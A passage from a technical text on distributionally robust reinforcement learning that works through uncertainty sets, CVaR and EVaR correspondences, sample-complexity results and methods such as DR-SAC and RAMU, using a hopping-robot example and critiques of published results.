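Q(hop) = 10 + 0.9 × (0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0) = 91.

Now let the uncertainty set contain every distribution within a total variation distance of 0.1. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, so the adversary can move 0.1 of the probability wherever it likes. It moves it from the upright state to the fallen one:

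Q(hop) = 10 + 0.9 × (0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0) = 82.

Shuffling also earns 10 and, in the nominal model, always leads to a state with V = 85, so its ordinary value is 86.5. Total variation allows outcomes that the nominal model rules out, so the adversary can send the hopper to the fallen state with probability 0.1, which lowers Q(shuffle) to 10 + 0.9 × 76.5 = 78.9. Hopping is still better, so V for this state becomes 82 in the next sweep.

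### Uncertainty sets and their duals

With a million states, finding the worst distribution directly would mean searching over a million probabilities for every state and action. For the usual sets, a dual formula reduces this to a search over a single number. In the table, p is the nominal distribution, q is the altered one and δ is the radius of the set. All expectations and variances are under p.

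| Set | Distance between p and q | Worst expected value of V |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | half the sum of absolute differences | max over z of E[min(V, z)] − δ(z − lowest V) |
| Chi-square | Σ (q − p)²/p | max over z of E[min(V, z)] − √(δ Var(min(V, z))) |
| Kullback–Leibler (KL) | Σ q log(q/p) | max over β ≥ 0 of −β log E[exp(−V/β)] − βδ |
| Wasserstein | least average distance that probability has to travel | max over λ ≥ 0 of E[min over s″ of V(s″) + λ·d(s′, s″)] − λδ |

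In the first two rows z runs from the lowest to the highest value of V. In the last, d(s′, s″) is the distance between two states. (A cap on the density ratio is another possible set, and leads to nested CVaR.)

The KL formula takes only a few lines to derive. For any β > 0 and any q that gives positive probability only where p does,

E_p[exp(−V/β)] = E_q[(p/q) exp(−V/β)] = E_q[exp(−V/β − log(q/p))].

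The average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average, so this is at least exp(−E_q[V]/β − KL), where KL is the distance between q and p. Taking logarithms and multiplying by −β gives

−β log E_p[exp(−V/β)] ≤ E_q[V] + β·KL ≤ E_q[V] + βδ.

Therefore E_q[V] is at least −β log E_p[exp(−V/β)] − βδ for every q in the set and every β. The two sides are equal if q is proportional to p·exp(−V/β) and lies on the edge of the set. Compared with p, the worst distribution shifts probability from high-value outcomes to low-value ones, and β controls how strongly.

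For the hop with δ = 0.1, β values of 50, 88 and 200 give 70.3, 74.3 and 67.4. The maximum is at about 88, where the probability of a fall is 0.257. Once the radius δ reaches log(1/0.1), or 2.3, the fall becomes certain and the best β is 0.

The sets do not rank the two actions in the same way, even at the same radius of 0.1:

| Set | Worst chance of a fall when hopping | Q(hop) | Q(shuffle) |
|---|---|---|---|
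| Nominal model only | 0.1 | **91** | 86.5 |
| Total variation | 0.2 | **82** | 78.9 |
| Chi-square | 0.195 | 82.5 | **86.5** |
| KL | 0.257 | 76.9 | **86.5** |

Chi-square and KL sets cannot add an outcome to which the nominal model gives zero probability, so shuffling is unaffected and becomes the better action. These sets suit an engineer who trusts the nominal model to rule out impossible outcomes. A Wasserstein set allows new outcomes but limits how far probability can move on average, so it suits errors that put the robot slightly off its predicted position.

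### Two meanings of "distributionally robust"

In *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2010), Xu and Mannor treat the model's parameters as random, with a distribution that is only partly known. The engineer supplies nested sets of parameter values, each with a confidence level, and the policy maximises expected return under the worst distribution consistent with these sets and confidence levels.

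Suppose the chance of a fall when hopping lies between 0.05 and 0.15 with at least 90 per cent confidence, and certainly between 0 and 0.5. The worst distribution puts 90 per cent of its weight on 0.15 and the rest on 0.5, so the average chance of a fall is 0.185. Xu and Mannor showed that such a problem reduces to an ordinary robust Markov decision process with a single uncertainty set. In this example, the set's upper end is 0.185, whereas a plain worst case would use 0.5.

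Today the term usually refers to a robust Markov decision process whose uncertainty set is a ball around each next-state distribution, as in the table of duals. These distributions describe where the robot goes next and need not involve parameters such as mass or friction, so the radius of the ball has no simple physical meaning. For example, we cannot work out from a KL radius of 0.1 how much extra torso mass the policy will tolerate.

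### How many samples robustness needs

Whether a robust policy needs more data than an ordinary one depends on the uncertainty set. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, and Chen and colleagues, in a 2026 monograph, compare the two under idealised conditions. There are S states and A actions, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a simulator of the nominal model supplies as many next states as requested for any state and action. The algorithm estimates the transition probabilities from these samples and then runs robust value iteration. The goal is a policy whose worst-case value is within ε of the best possible from every state.

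The table leaves out constants and logarithms. The last column compares the formulas with ordinary learning at γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.1.

| Problem | Total samples | Relative to ordinary learning |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | SA / ((1 − γ)³ε²) | 1 |
| Total variation | SA / ((1 − γ)² max(1 − γ, δ) ε²) | 0.1 |
| Chi-square, sufficient | ordinary × (1 + max(√δ, δ)/(1 − γ)) | about 33 |
| Chi-square, necessary | ordinary × (1 + δ/(1 − γ)) | 11 |

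The total variation rate holds for ε up to 1/√max(1 − γ, δ), and a matching lower bound shows that no method can do substantially better for most radii. For chi-square, the sufficient and necessary numbers of samples agree if δ is below about (1 − γ)² or above about 1. Between those values, they can differ by a factor of up to 1/√(1 − γ).

Total variation helps because it narrows the range of values. From any state, the adversary can move to the worst state with probability δ, so the gap G between the highest and lowest values satisfies G ≤ 1 + γ(1 − δ)G, which gives G ≤ 1/(1 − γ(1 − δ)). At γ = 0.99, the gap can be as large as 100 without the adversary but is at most about 9 with δ = 0.1. A smaller gap makes the estimates less noisy. The saving therefore comes from a more pessimistic goal, not from the simulator giving more information about the real robot.

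Chi-square sets magnify small errors in the estimated probabilities of rare events. If a fall has probability 0.0001, an adversary with δ = 0.1 can raise it to about 0.0033. If the samples happen to include no falls, the estimated probability is 0 and the adversary cannot raise it. An error of 0.0001 in the model therefore becomes an error about 33 times as large in the robust update. A total variation adversary adds 0.1 in both cases. Rates for many other sets are less settled, and Chi and colleagues call tight bounds for broad families of sets an open question.

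A learner that must act in the nominal environment, without a simulator it can set to any state, cannot learn the values of states it never visits. Under total variation, the adversary can send it to such states. Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection*, proved that this makes efficient learning impossible in general. They avoid the problem by assuming that the worst state has a value of zero, as when a fall ends the episode and rewards are never negative. For episodes of H steps, their algorithm then needs on the order of min(H, 1/δ)·H²SA/ε² episodes. This has the same form as the total variation rate, with H in place of 1/(1 − γ).

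### DR-SAC: a KL ball in continuous control

These rates apply to finite tables, but a hopper has continuous states and torques. Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DR-SAC*, extended the KL version to such problems. They build on soft actor-critic (SAC), which trains a critic network to estimate Q and an actor network to choose actions that the critic rates highly. SAC also rewards the policy for keeping its actions varied. The value of a state is

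V(s) = E[Q(s, a) − η log π(a | s)],

where η sets the size of this bonus. DR-SAC learns from a fixed dataset and trains the critic towards the worst case in a KL ball:

r + γ · max over β of { −β log E[exp(−V(s′)/β)] − βδ }.

Finding the best β separately for each of a million recorded transitions is slow. Cui and colleagues instead train one network g(s, a) to output β by maximising the average of the bracket over the dataset. Because g can output a different β for every state and action, a flexible enough network finds the same maxima. If it falls short, the bracket is too low, so apart from sampling error, an inaccurate β can only make the critic too cautious. On the pendulum, training took 4.7 minutes with g and 260 minutes with the exact search.

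The expectation inside the logarithm causes a subtler problem. In a continuous space the dataset almost never contains the same state and action twice, so there is only one recorded next state for each. With one sample, −β log exp(−V/β) is simply V, the best β is 0, and the robust update turns into the ordinary one. DR-SAC therefore trains a variational autoencoder, a network that generates random next states resembling the recorded ones, and averages over several of them. (The total variation dual is linear in the nominal probabilities and does not have this problem.)

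Each training step then runs as follows:

1. Update the autoencoder and generate next states for a batch of recorded states and actions.
2. Improve g by a few gradient steps. Five were enough.
3. Update the value network, then train several Q networks towards the robust target. The value and policy updates use the lowest of their estimates.
4. Update the policy and η as in SAC.

Cui and colleagues prove that the underlying iteration converges to the best robust policy when there are finitely many actions and the updates are exact. The proof does not cover the neural networks.

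DR-SAC was tested on five simulated tasks, with a million recorded transitions for each, and returns were averaged over 50 test episodes. When the pendulum's length changed by 20 per cent, DR-SAC did 35 per cent better than SAC. On a lunar lander with engine power altered by 20 per cent, it scored 240, while every other method fell below 180. The headline result, a return 9.8 times SAC's, comes from the same lander with power cut by 30 per cent. The ratio alone is weak evidence, since it can be large simply because SAC's return was close to zero. The gain was more modest on the half-cheetah, where DR-SAC stayed above 6,300 and SAC declined to below 5,950 when the damping of the back joints changed by up to 50 per cent.

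DR-SAC took about two to three times as long to train as SAC, while the main robust competitor, robust fitted Q-iteration (RFQI), took up to 23 times as long as DR-SAC. The comparison of their returns is less convincing. Cui and colleagues chose DR-SAC's radius for each task by trying several values and keeping the most robust, then used the same number for RFQI on three of the tasks, even though DR-SAC's radius is in KL divergence and RFQI's is in total variation. On the cart-pole task the radius was 0.75, and a total variation ball of that size contains the whole KL ball and much more, so RFQI had to guard against a much stronger adversary.

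The source of the robustness is also uncertain. The pendulum and half-cheetah simulators are deterministic, so each state and action always lead to the same next state. A KL ball of any radius around such a transition contains only that transition, so an exact solution would be no more robust than SAC. The gains on these tasks presumably depend on the autoencoder, which generates states scattered around the true one. If so, the size of the scatter matters as much as the radius, and a more accurate autoencoder could make the policy less robust.

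### Growing the radius during training

A radius that looks small can have a severe effect, because the adversary acts at every step. A hopper that falls with probability 0.001 per step completes a 1,000-step episode 37 per cent of the time. With a total variation radius of 0.01, the adversary can raise the probability of a fall to 0.011 per step, which cuts the chance of completing the episode to about 1 in 60,000. Nearly every policy then appears almost certain to fail, so the program has little to learn from.

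Satheesh, Powell and Aggarwal (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, start with a small radius and enlarge it during training. Their method, DR-SPCRL, uses β to set the pace. In the KL formula, raising δ by a small amount lowers the worst-case value by β times that amount. For the hop, where β is about 88, going from 0.10 to 0.11 costs about 0.9. Added up over a discounted episode, the cost per unit of radius is γ/(1 − γ) times the average β. After each round of training, DR-SPCRL changes the radius by

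δ ← δ − κ [ γ/(1 − γ) · (average β) + 2c(δ − δ_target) ],

and keeps it between 0 and the target. The first term in the bracket holds the radius back when robustness is expensive, and the second pulls it towards the target. The step size κ and the strength c are settings.

The radius stops moving when the two terms balance, which can happen before it reaches the target. With γ = 0.99, an average β of 1 and c = 100, the radius settles about 0.5 short of the target. The convergence theorem therefore includes an error that more training does not remove. A larger c reduces this error but also moves the radius towards the target faster, which weakens the curriculum.

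Satheesh and colleagues interpret β as a measure of how much the agent is struggling. However, β also grows with the spread of the values. Doubling all rewards doubles β, so c needs retuning for each task. An untrained agent that expects a low return everywhere would have a small β, and the rule could enlarge the radius too early.

The experiments add DR-SPCRL to three standard algorithms, including PPO and DDPG, on four simulated robots, with a target KL radius of 1. At that radius, the adversary can make the worst next state certain if that state's nominal probability is at least 37 per cent. Each policy trained for a million steps, and the results average five random seeds. The table gives mean returns when each physical parameter is rescaled at random by up to 30 per cent.

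| Robot and algorithm | No robustness | Fixed radius of 1 | Random radius | DR-SPCRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, PPO | 856 | 998 | 1083 | **1602** |
| Walker, PPO | 915 | 393 | 503 | **1078** |
| Hopper, PPO | 562 | 394 | 383 | **654** |
| Hopper, DDPG | 512 | 601 | **920** | 832 |

With PPO on the walker and the hopper, training at a fixed radius of 1 gave lower returns in altered environments than training with no robustness. The theory allows this, because the test averages over random changes while the training objective guards against the worst change at every step. DR-SPCRL avoided this loss in all four rows, and Satheesh and colleagues report an average gain of 24.1 per cent over non-robust training and other ways of setting the radius.

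On the hopper with DDPG, however, drawing the radius at random did better than DR-SPCRL, although DR-SPCRL's confidence interval there is ±455 points. The hopper returns are also low. A hopper earns about 1,000 just by staying up for a full episode, so an average of 654 means that it often falls. Satheesh and colleagues call the random-radius method "domain randomization", but it randomises only the radius δ, not mass or friction. Their comparison therefore does not show whether a KL ball with a well-paced radius protects a robot better than training it on many different masses.

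## When a CVaR objective is a distributionally robust objective

The dual formula for CVaR expresses it as the lowest mean an adversary can produce by changing the probabilities of the outcomes, making each at most 1/α times as likely. A CVaR objective is therefore always robust to such changes in the probabilities of the outcomes it averages over, which may be models, whole episodes or the next states of a single step.

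### Reweighting the models

Take models as the outcomes, and let D be the source distribution. The dual formula then reads

CVaR of J(θ, m) = min over D′ of E over m drawn from D′ of J(θ, m),

where D′ runs over all distributions that make no group of models more than 1/α times as likely as under D. Maximising both sides over θ turns model-level CVaR into a distributionally robust objective. The proof needs nothing beyond the dual formula. The adversary picks D′ once, knowing the policy, and the drawn model then stays fixed for the whole episode, unlike in a rectangular set.

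In EPOpt's source distribution, the hopper's torso mass follows a normal curve centred on 6 and cut off at 3 and 9. Suppose a factory builds hoppers whose masses follow the same curve centred on 8, with the same cut-offs. The ratio of the new density to the source density is highest at mass 9, where it is about 7.6. At α = 0.1 the limit on this ratio is 10, so the average return over these hoppers cannot be lower than the CVaR. If the curve is centred on 9, the ratio reaches about 14 and the guarantee no longer holds. Ratios for independent parameters multiply, so if the friction also shifts by as many standard deviations as the mass does in the first case, the combined ratio reaches about 57.

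The CVaR is harder to guarantee for a single robot, because the adversary can put all its weight on one model only if that model's source probability is at least α. In the earlier table of three hopper policies, for example, policy C has a CVaR of 55 over the worst two of five masses but returns only 40 at mass 9. With a continuous source distribution, every exact mass has probability zero, so one can guarantee only that a robot drawn from D has a probability of at most α of an expected return below the CVaR. However small α is, the adversary can't choose a model that D excludes, because it can only rescale the probabilities in D.

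Apart from sampling error, the guarantee also holds for the episode-level CVaR that EPOpt improves, since this never exceeds model-level CVaR.

### Reweighting whole episodes

Static CVaR applies to the return of the whole episode, even when there is only one model. Its adversary reweights trajectories, whereas the adversary in a robust Markov decision process changes transition probabilities. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, connect the two. They let an adversary multiply the probability of each transition by a factor δₜ(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁). The new probabilities must still add up to one, and along every trajectory the factors must satisfy

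δ₁ × δ₂ × … × δ_T ≤ 1/α.

Their Proposition 1 states, in terms of returns, that static CVaR is the lowest expected return that such an adversary can bring about.

One direction is easy to prove. The product of the factors is the density ratio of the whole trajectory. This ratio lies between 0 and 1/α and averages to one, so it satisfies the constraints in the dual formula. The adversary can therefore never push the expected return below CVaR.

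For the other direction, start from the worst reweighting w of whole episodes and split it into steps. Let Wₜ be the average of w over all the ways in which an episode can continue from its history up to time t. Then W₀ = 1 and W_T = w. Choose the factors

δₜ = Wₜ / Wₜ₋₁.

At each step they average to one, because the average of Wₜ over the next states is Wₜ₋₁. Multiplied together they give w, because the intermediate terms cancel. (If Wₜ₋₁ is zero, the adversary never lets the episode get there, and the factor does not matter.)

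The argument assumes a known starting state and a deterministic policy. Suppose a policy chooses with equal probability between an action that always returns 0 and one that always returns 1. Its CVaR at α = ½ is 0, but its expected return stays at ½ because the transitions have no randomness for an adversary to change. For the same reason, the CVaR that EPOpt improves also includes low returns caused by torque noise, which is unrelated to errors in the simulator.

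A small example shows how the adversary spends its budget. It counts losses, so CVaR is the average over the largest ones. In each of three steps there is an independent 10 per cent chance of losing 1. The mean total loss is 0.3. Three losses have probability 0.001, two have 0.027 and one has 0.243, so the worst tenth of episodes contains all of the first two groups and 0.072 of the third. At α = 0.1, static CVaR is

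(3 × 0.001 + 2 × 0.027 + 1 × 0.072) / 0.1 = 1.29.

The formula for δₜ gives the probability of a loss that the adversary sets at each step:

| Losses so far | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.58 | 1 |
| One | – | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Two | – | – | 0.10 |

After two losses the adversary has used its whole budget, so the third step keeps its ordinary 10 per cent chance of loss. The adversary would need a factor of 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 to make all three losses certain, but it has only 10.

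### Proposition 1 needs an adversary with a memory

The adversary in the table has to know how many losses have already occurred, but in Proposition 1 as published, each factor depends only on the previous state, the previous action and the time. The proof in the preprint of *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* replaces the product of one-step factors with an arbitrary weight on the episode. The splitting argument above justifies this replacement if the factors may depend on the whole history, but the replacement can fail if they may not.

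The following check does not come from the paper. A fair coin decides whether the first loss is 0 or 1. The process then passes through a middle state that is the same in both cases, which erases the memory of the first toss, and a second fair coin decides another loss of 0 or 1. The total is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼. At α = ¾, CVaR is

(2 × ¼ + 1 × ½) / ¾ = 4/3.

Let p and q be the altered probabilities of a loss on the first and second coin. Since q cannot depend on the first toss, the factors for two losses are 2p and 2q, and the budget requires 4pq ≤ 4/3. The expected loss, p + q, is largest when the adversary uses the whole budget on one coin, with p = ⅔ and q = ½. This gives 7/6, which is less than 4/3.

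An adversary that remembers the first coin's result closes the gap. It again sets the probability of the first loss to ⅔. If that loss occurs, it leaves the second coin fair; otherwise, it makes the second loss certain. The expected total loss is ⅔ + ⅔ × ½ + ⅓ × 1 = 4/3.

So static CVaR is at least as cautious as Proposition 1 guarantees, and sometimes more so. The worst-case weight on an episode depends only on its return, so adding the running total of rewards to the state gives the adversary enough memory to close this gap.

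Real modelling errors may not obey such a budget. An anonymous reviewer of *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* found the budget unintuitive and asked whether it did anything besides make the mathematics easier. Chow, Tamar and colleagues replied by pointing to earlier work in which errors occur independently from step to step, so that their total along a trajectory is bounded. They conceded that nobody had yet linked their own budget to a statistical model of parameter uncertainty.

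The same reviewer asked whether very small factors on good transitions could do as much harm as large factors on bad ones. Chow, Tamar and colleagues answered that the upper limit implies a lower one, because probabilities add up to one. This lower limit protects common successes much better than rare ones. Removing a 1 per cent chance of success multiplies the probability of everything else by only 1.01, so an adversary with a budget of 10 can do it in 229 steps of one episode. Making a 1 per cent chance of failure certain takes a factor of 100, so the adversary cannot do it even once, even with its full budget.

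### Reweighting every step

Nested CVaR replaces the average over next states in the Bellman equation by their CVaR:

V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ · CVaR of V(s′) }.

The dual formula gives the CVaR of V(s′) as the lowest average of V under any next-state distribution p with p(s′) ≤ p₀(s′)/α, where p₀ is the nominal distribution. This makes the equation a robust Bellman equation, with a rectangular uncertainty set that caps the density ratio at every step. *Robustness and risk-sensitivity in Markov decision processes* (Osogami, 2012) proved the equivalence for a finite horizon by working backwards from the last step. The CVaR and robust problems have the same value and the same best action in every state. The adversary needs no memory of earlier steps, because the cap applies to each step separately.

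Osogami's basic theorem assumes that the reward is fixed once state and action are known, and a second theorem covers random rewards by applying CVaR to each of them too. (An implementer should watch the symbol α. His uncertainty set uses it for the tail fraction, but his explicit formula for CVaR uses it for the confidence level. The equivalence needs the tail fraction in both.)

In the three-step example, a cap of 10 lets the adversary make every loss certain, so nested CVaR is 3, compared with 1.29 for static CVaR and a mean of 0.3. The gap widens with the number of steps. For 100 independent, normally distributed rewards, each with a standard deviation of 1, static CVaR at α = 0.1 is about 18 below the expected total and nested CVaR is about 176 below it.

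For this reason Chow, Tamar and colleagues call the nested measure very conservative and their own perturbations much less so. This is a good rule for many small, repeated risks, but it does not hold universally. Suppose an episode enters state A or state B with equal probability. State A always costs 2. State B costs 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. At α = ½, B has a CVaR of 0.1 × 10 / 0.5 = 2, the same as A, so nested CVaR is 2. Static CVaR is

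(0.05 × 10 + 0.45 × 2) / 0.5 = 2.8.

The static adversary first lowers the probability of B from 0.5 to 0.1, a factor of 0.2. In B it can then multiply the probability of the large loss by 10, because the product of the two factors is 2, which is within its cap. An adversary with a cap of 2 at every step cannot use a low factor at one step to allow a higher one later. An engineer who replaces static CVaR with nested CVaR for extra safety may therefore lose protection against a rare disaster in a seldom-visited state.

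The correspondence extends beyond CVaR, because every coherent risk measure is a worst-case mean over some set of reweightings. Osogami lets the adversary raise the total probability of the worst outcomes from its nominal value t to at most g(t), where g is a concave function. Setting g(t) = min(t/α, 1) gives CVaR, and other concave functions give weighted averages of CVaRs at several levels, which can still give some weight to the good outcomes. Bäuerle and Glauner (2020), in *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures*, extend the link to general state spaces, unbounded costs and infinite horizons, and use it to interpret the step-by-step objective in terms of the whole process. *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes and their Connection to Risk Measures* (2020) starts from the robust problem and identifies some uncertainty sets for which it amounts to minimising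 a coherent risk measure.

### Entropic value at risk and the Kullback–Leibler ball

The adversary of CVaR has a limit on each density ratio. If its limit is on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence instead, the matching risk measure is entropic value at risk (EVaR). Hau and colleagues give both of its forms for rewards:

EVaR(R) = max over c > 0 of −(1/c) log( E[exp(−cR)] / α )
= min of E_q[R] over all q with KL(q, p) ≤ −log α,

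where p is the original distribution. With β = 1/c, the first line is the dual formula for a KL ball of radius δ = −log α. The radius of 0.1 in the earlier example of one hop thus corresponds to the EVaR of the next state's value at a level of about 0.90, while α = 0.1 corresponds to a radius of 2.3.

At the same α, EVaR is never higher than CVaR, because its KL ball contains every reweighting that CVaR permits. CVaR limits the density ratio to at most 1/α, so the average logarithm of the ratio cannot exceed log(1/α). In the three-step example at α = 0.1, EVaR applied to the whole episode gives an expected loss of 1.82, between static and nested CVaR.

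Here the adversary raises the chance of a loss to about 0.61 at every step, regardless of earlier steps. It weights each episode in proportion to exp(−cR). Since R is a sum, the weight is a product of one factor per step, and the rewards already collected cancel out of later decisions. The adversary therefore doesn't need to track what has happened so far, as it would for static CVaR.

Osogami proves a related result in which a penalty replaces the limit on the adversary. For a fixed c, maximising −(1/c) log E[exp(−cR)] is equivalent to maximising the worst-case value of the expected return plus 1/c times the KL divergence summed over the steps. His formula gives the penalty's coefficient as the risk parameter c, but it has to be 1/c, because the measure becomes the ordinary mean as c approaches 0, and that requires an infinite penalty.

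Foffano, Russo and Proutiere (2025), in *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, build a training method on the static correspondence. They train a diffusion model, a network that generates whole trajectories by removing noise in stages, and steer it towards low-return trajectories, from which the policy learns. Ideally, the steering would select exactly the worst fraction α of trajectories. Since these aren't known in advance, they use weights proportional to exp(−cR) and tune the strength of the steering to stay within CVaR's limit of 1/α.

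These weights have the form of EVaR's worst case, which is a poor match for CVaR's. In the three-step example, if every episode's ratio must stay at or below 10, the strongest exponential weighting gives an expected loss of 0.65, about half the 1.29 under CVaR's worst-case weighting. Training within this limit would therefore prepare the policy for a milder worst case than the stated objective does.

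### CVaR inside an uncertainty set

If the nominal probabilities may be wrong, one can optimize the worst CVaR over an uncertainty set of distributions. If the set contains every distribution whose density ratio to the nominal one is at most K, the worst CVaR at level α equals the ordinary CVaR at level α/K. Choosing a distribution from the set multiplies probabilities by at most K, and CVaR then multiplies them by at most 1/α. Together, these two steps can produce every reweighting with a ratio up to K/α. An engineer who wants protection at α = 0.2, but trusts the source distribution only to within a factor of 2, can therefore train at α = 0.1.

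Ni and Lai (2024), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Value-at-Risk*, apply this rule to transition probabilities, with a limit of K at every step. The rule fails there because a limit of K on each step does not keep the whole episode within K. With α = 1 and K = 10 in the three-step example, the first adversary alone can make every loss certain, so the correct value is 3, but the formula gives CVaR at level 0.1, which is 1.29.

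For a KL ball of radius log κ, Ni and Lai obtain EVaR at the level α/κ^(1/α). This formula can overestimate or underestimate the worst-case CVaR. If κ = 1, the set contains only the nominal model, so the answer should be plain CVaR, but the formula gives EVaR, which is 1.82 instead of 1.29 in the three-step example. The formula can also be too low, even in a single step. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the loss is 0 or 1. A radius of 0.0201 is just enough to raise the probability of a loss of 1 to 60 per cent. At α = 0.6 the worst-case CVaR is then 1, but the formula gives about 0.97, slightly below the worst case it is meant to bound.

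Ni and Lai also define a new risk measure, NCVaR, for limits that vary with the state and action, so that an engineer can trust some transitions more than others. Their reduction again combines limits on single steps into one measure of the whole episode's cost, so the same objection applies.

### Doubting the model at every step

Queeney and Benosman (2023), in *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*, combine a distribution over models with an adversary that acts at every step. For each state and action, they assume a separate distribution over candidate transition probabilities. At every step, they average over the possible next states under each candidate, then apply a coherent risk measure across the candidates. Their main theorem shows that this is equivalent to a distributionally robust problem in which the adversary reweights the candidates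 separately for each state and action. They use two such adversaries, one for the reward and one for a cost that must stay below a limit.

The theorem spares the program from searching for the adversary, since computing the risk measure has the same effect. The method, called RAMU, works as follows:

1. Record a transition from s to s′ in a single training environment.
2. Generate five altered next states by stretching or shrinking each coordinate of the movement from s to s′ by a random amount of up to 20 per cent.
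3. Compute the usual target for the critic network from each of the five, and sort the targets from worst to best.
4. Train the critic on a weighted average of them.

The weights come from a concave curve g, as in Osogami's theorem. Queeney and Benosman use the Wang transform, a curve from insurance mathematics. At their setting, the weights on the five candidates, from worst to best, are about 0.46, 0.23, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.06, so all five affect the result.

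In a stochastic environment, the program is more conservative than the theorem because it sorts the candidates after each recorded transition, before averaging over the randomness. In effect, the adversary can choose a candidate after seeing the outcome.

The tests use five simulated control tasks with altered physics, a cost limit of 100 per episode and five random seeds. The second column gives the share of trained policies that kept the cost within the limit, across all tasks and altered environments. Reward and cost are relative to those of ordinary safe training.

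| Training | Within the limit | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One environment, ordinary safe training | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| RAMU with a plain average | 74% | 1.05 | 0.67 |
| RAMU with the Wang transform | 80% | 1.08 | 0.51 |
| Domain randomisation over the tested parameter | 76% | 1.14 | 0.72 |
| Domain randomisation over another parameter | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Adversary that interferes with actions | 82% | 1.05 | 0.48 |

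Averaging over altered transitions accounts for 23 of the 29 percentage points that RAMU gains, and risk aversion accounts for the other 6. The theorem concerns the risk measure, but most of the improvement comes from using a spread of models. RAMU does not need a simulator with adjustable physics, which is an advantage when training has to take place on hardware.

### What a real environment can still do

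These guarantees cover only the distributions the adversary may choose, and a real robot may not match any of them. If the simulator is deterministic, a limit on the density ratio permits only the simulated transitions, as does DR-SAC's KL ball. Static or nested CVaR in a single deterministic simulator therefore provides no guarantee if the simulator's torso mass is wrong.

Adding noise to the simulator gives limited protection against a wrong mass, because the error affects every step. If the transitions that actually occur are each just 0.23 per cent more likely on the robot than in the simulator, the density ratio reaches 10 after 1,000 steps, which is the most that static CVaR at α = 0.1 covers. If the noise is normally distributed, any constant shift in its mean makes the ratio unbounded, so static CVaR does not cover it at any α above zero. EVaR at α = 0.1 does cover such a shift, but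 only up to about 0.07 standard deviations at each of 1,000 steps.

Nested CVaR renews its budget at every step and can absorb larger errors, but it also guards against many changes that no physical robot would show. Drawing whole models from a source distribution avoids both problems. If that distribution contains a heavier torso, the adversary can move to it for the entire episode using only a single factor of its budget. Queeney and Benosman accordingly name the user's choice of distribution and risk measure as the main limitation of their method. In their tests, randomising the wrong parameter left only 55 per cent of policies within the cost limit, hardly more than the 51 per cent without randomisation.

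Even when the target lies within the permitted set, the guarantee is only that the expected return will be no lower than the policy's true CVaR. That CVaR may be low, and the engineer has to estimate it from a finite number of episodes. A hopper with a CVaR of 400 may be robust in this sense and still fall over in most of its episodes.

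## Why planning for static CVaR is hard

To maximize mean return, a policy needs only the current state, because the rewards already collected add the same amount to every possible future. But static CVaR depends on which episodes end in the worst fraction α, and past rewards help determine which ones do. A planner therefore has to track something besides the state, and for several years the most popular method for doing so relied on a false theorem.

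### A plan that the robot later abandons

Suppose an episode has two steps. In the first, a robot receives a reward of 0 or 50 with equal probability, whatever it does. Either way it arrives in the same state, where it can play safe for a guaranteed 20 or gamble on 0 or 60 with equal probability. The table compares the four possible plans at α = 0.5.

| After a reward of 0 | After a reward of 50 | Four equally likely returns | CVaR |
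|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 20, 20, 70, 70 | 20 |
| Safe | Gamble | 20, 20, 50, 110 | 20 |
| Gamble | Gamble | 0, 60, 50, 110 | 25 |
| Gamble | Safe | 0, 60, 70, 70 | **30** |

The best plan is to gamble after a 0 and play safe after a 50. After a 0, the episode will be in the worst half anyway, so the robot should maximise its average reward, and the gamble averages 30. After a 50, losing the gamble would put an otherwise good episode in the worst half.

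Now suppose the robot collects 0 and plans again, applying CVaR at 0.5 to the return still to come. The safe action has a CVaR of 20 and the gamble has a CVaR of 0, so the robot abandons its original plan and plays safe. It would also play safe after collecting 50. A robot that replans like this has a CVaR of 20 over whole episodes, but it would have had 30 if it had kept to its first plan. This conflict between the two plans is called time inconsistency. It arises without any surprise or new information about the environment, because the worst half of all episodes differs from the worst half of the episodes that begin with a 0. Nested CVaR avoids the conflict by applying the risk measure at every step from the start, but it then optimises a different quantity.

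EPOpt's policy has no record of past rewards. In the example, such a policy has to treat both cases alike, so its CVaR can be at most 25. Randomizing does not help, because gambling with probability q gives a CVaR of 20 + 5q, which peaks at 25 when q = 1. Better gradient estimates cannot recover the missing 5 points. For the hopper the loss may be small, because a fall ends the episode and leaves no later decisions to adapt.

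### Adding the running return to the state

The maximum formula for CVaR suggests a remedy. For a fixed threshold z, maximising z − E[(z − R)⁺]/α over policies means minimising the expected shortfall below z. That is an ordinary expected value, so a program can plan for it step by step if the state includes y, the return still needed to reach z. Let W(s, y) be the smallest expected shortfall from state s. At the end of the episode it is y if y is positive and 0 otherwise. Before that,

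W(s, y) = min over a of γ · E[ W(s′, (y − r)/γ) ].

Dividing by γ restates the remaining target in the units of the next step. Finally, the program chooses the z that maximises z − W(s₀, z)/α, where s₀ is the starting state.

In the example, take z = 60 and no discounting. After a reward of 0, the robot still needs 60. The safe action leaves a shortfall of 40, and the gamble leaves 60 or 0, which averages 30, so the robot gambles. After a reward of 50, it needs only 10. The safe action leaves no shortfall and the gamble leaves an average of 5, so the robot plays safe. The average shortfall across the two cases is 15, and the formula gives 60 − 15/0.5 = 30.

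According to *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, Bäuerle and Ott proved in 2011 that a policy using the state and the cost accumulated so far can be optimal for CVaR. The method is sound because it maximises over both the policy and the threshold, and the order of the two maximisations doesn't affect the result.

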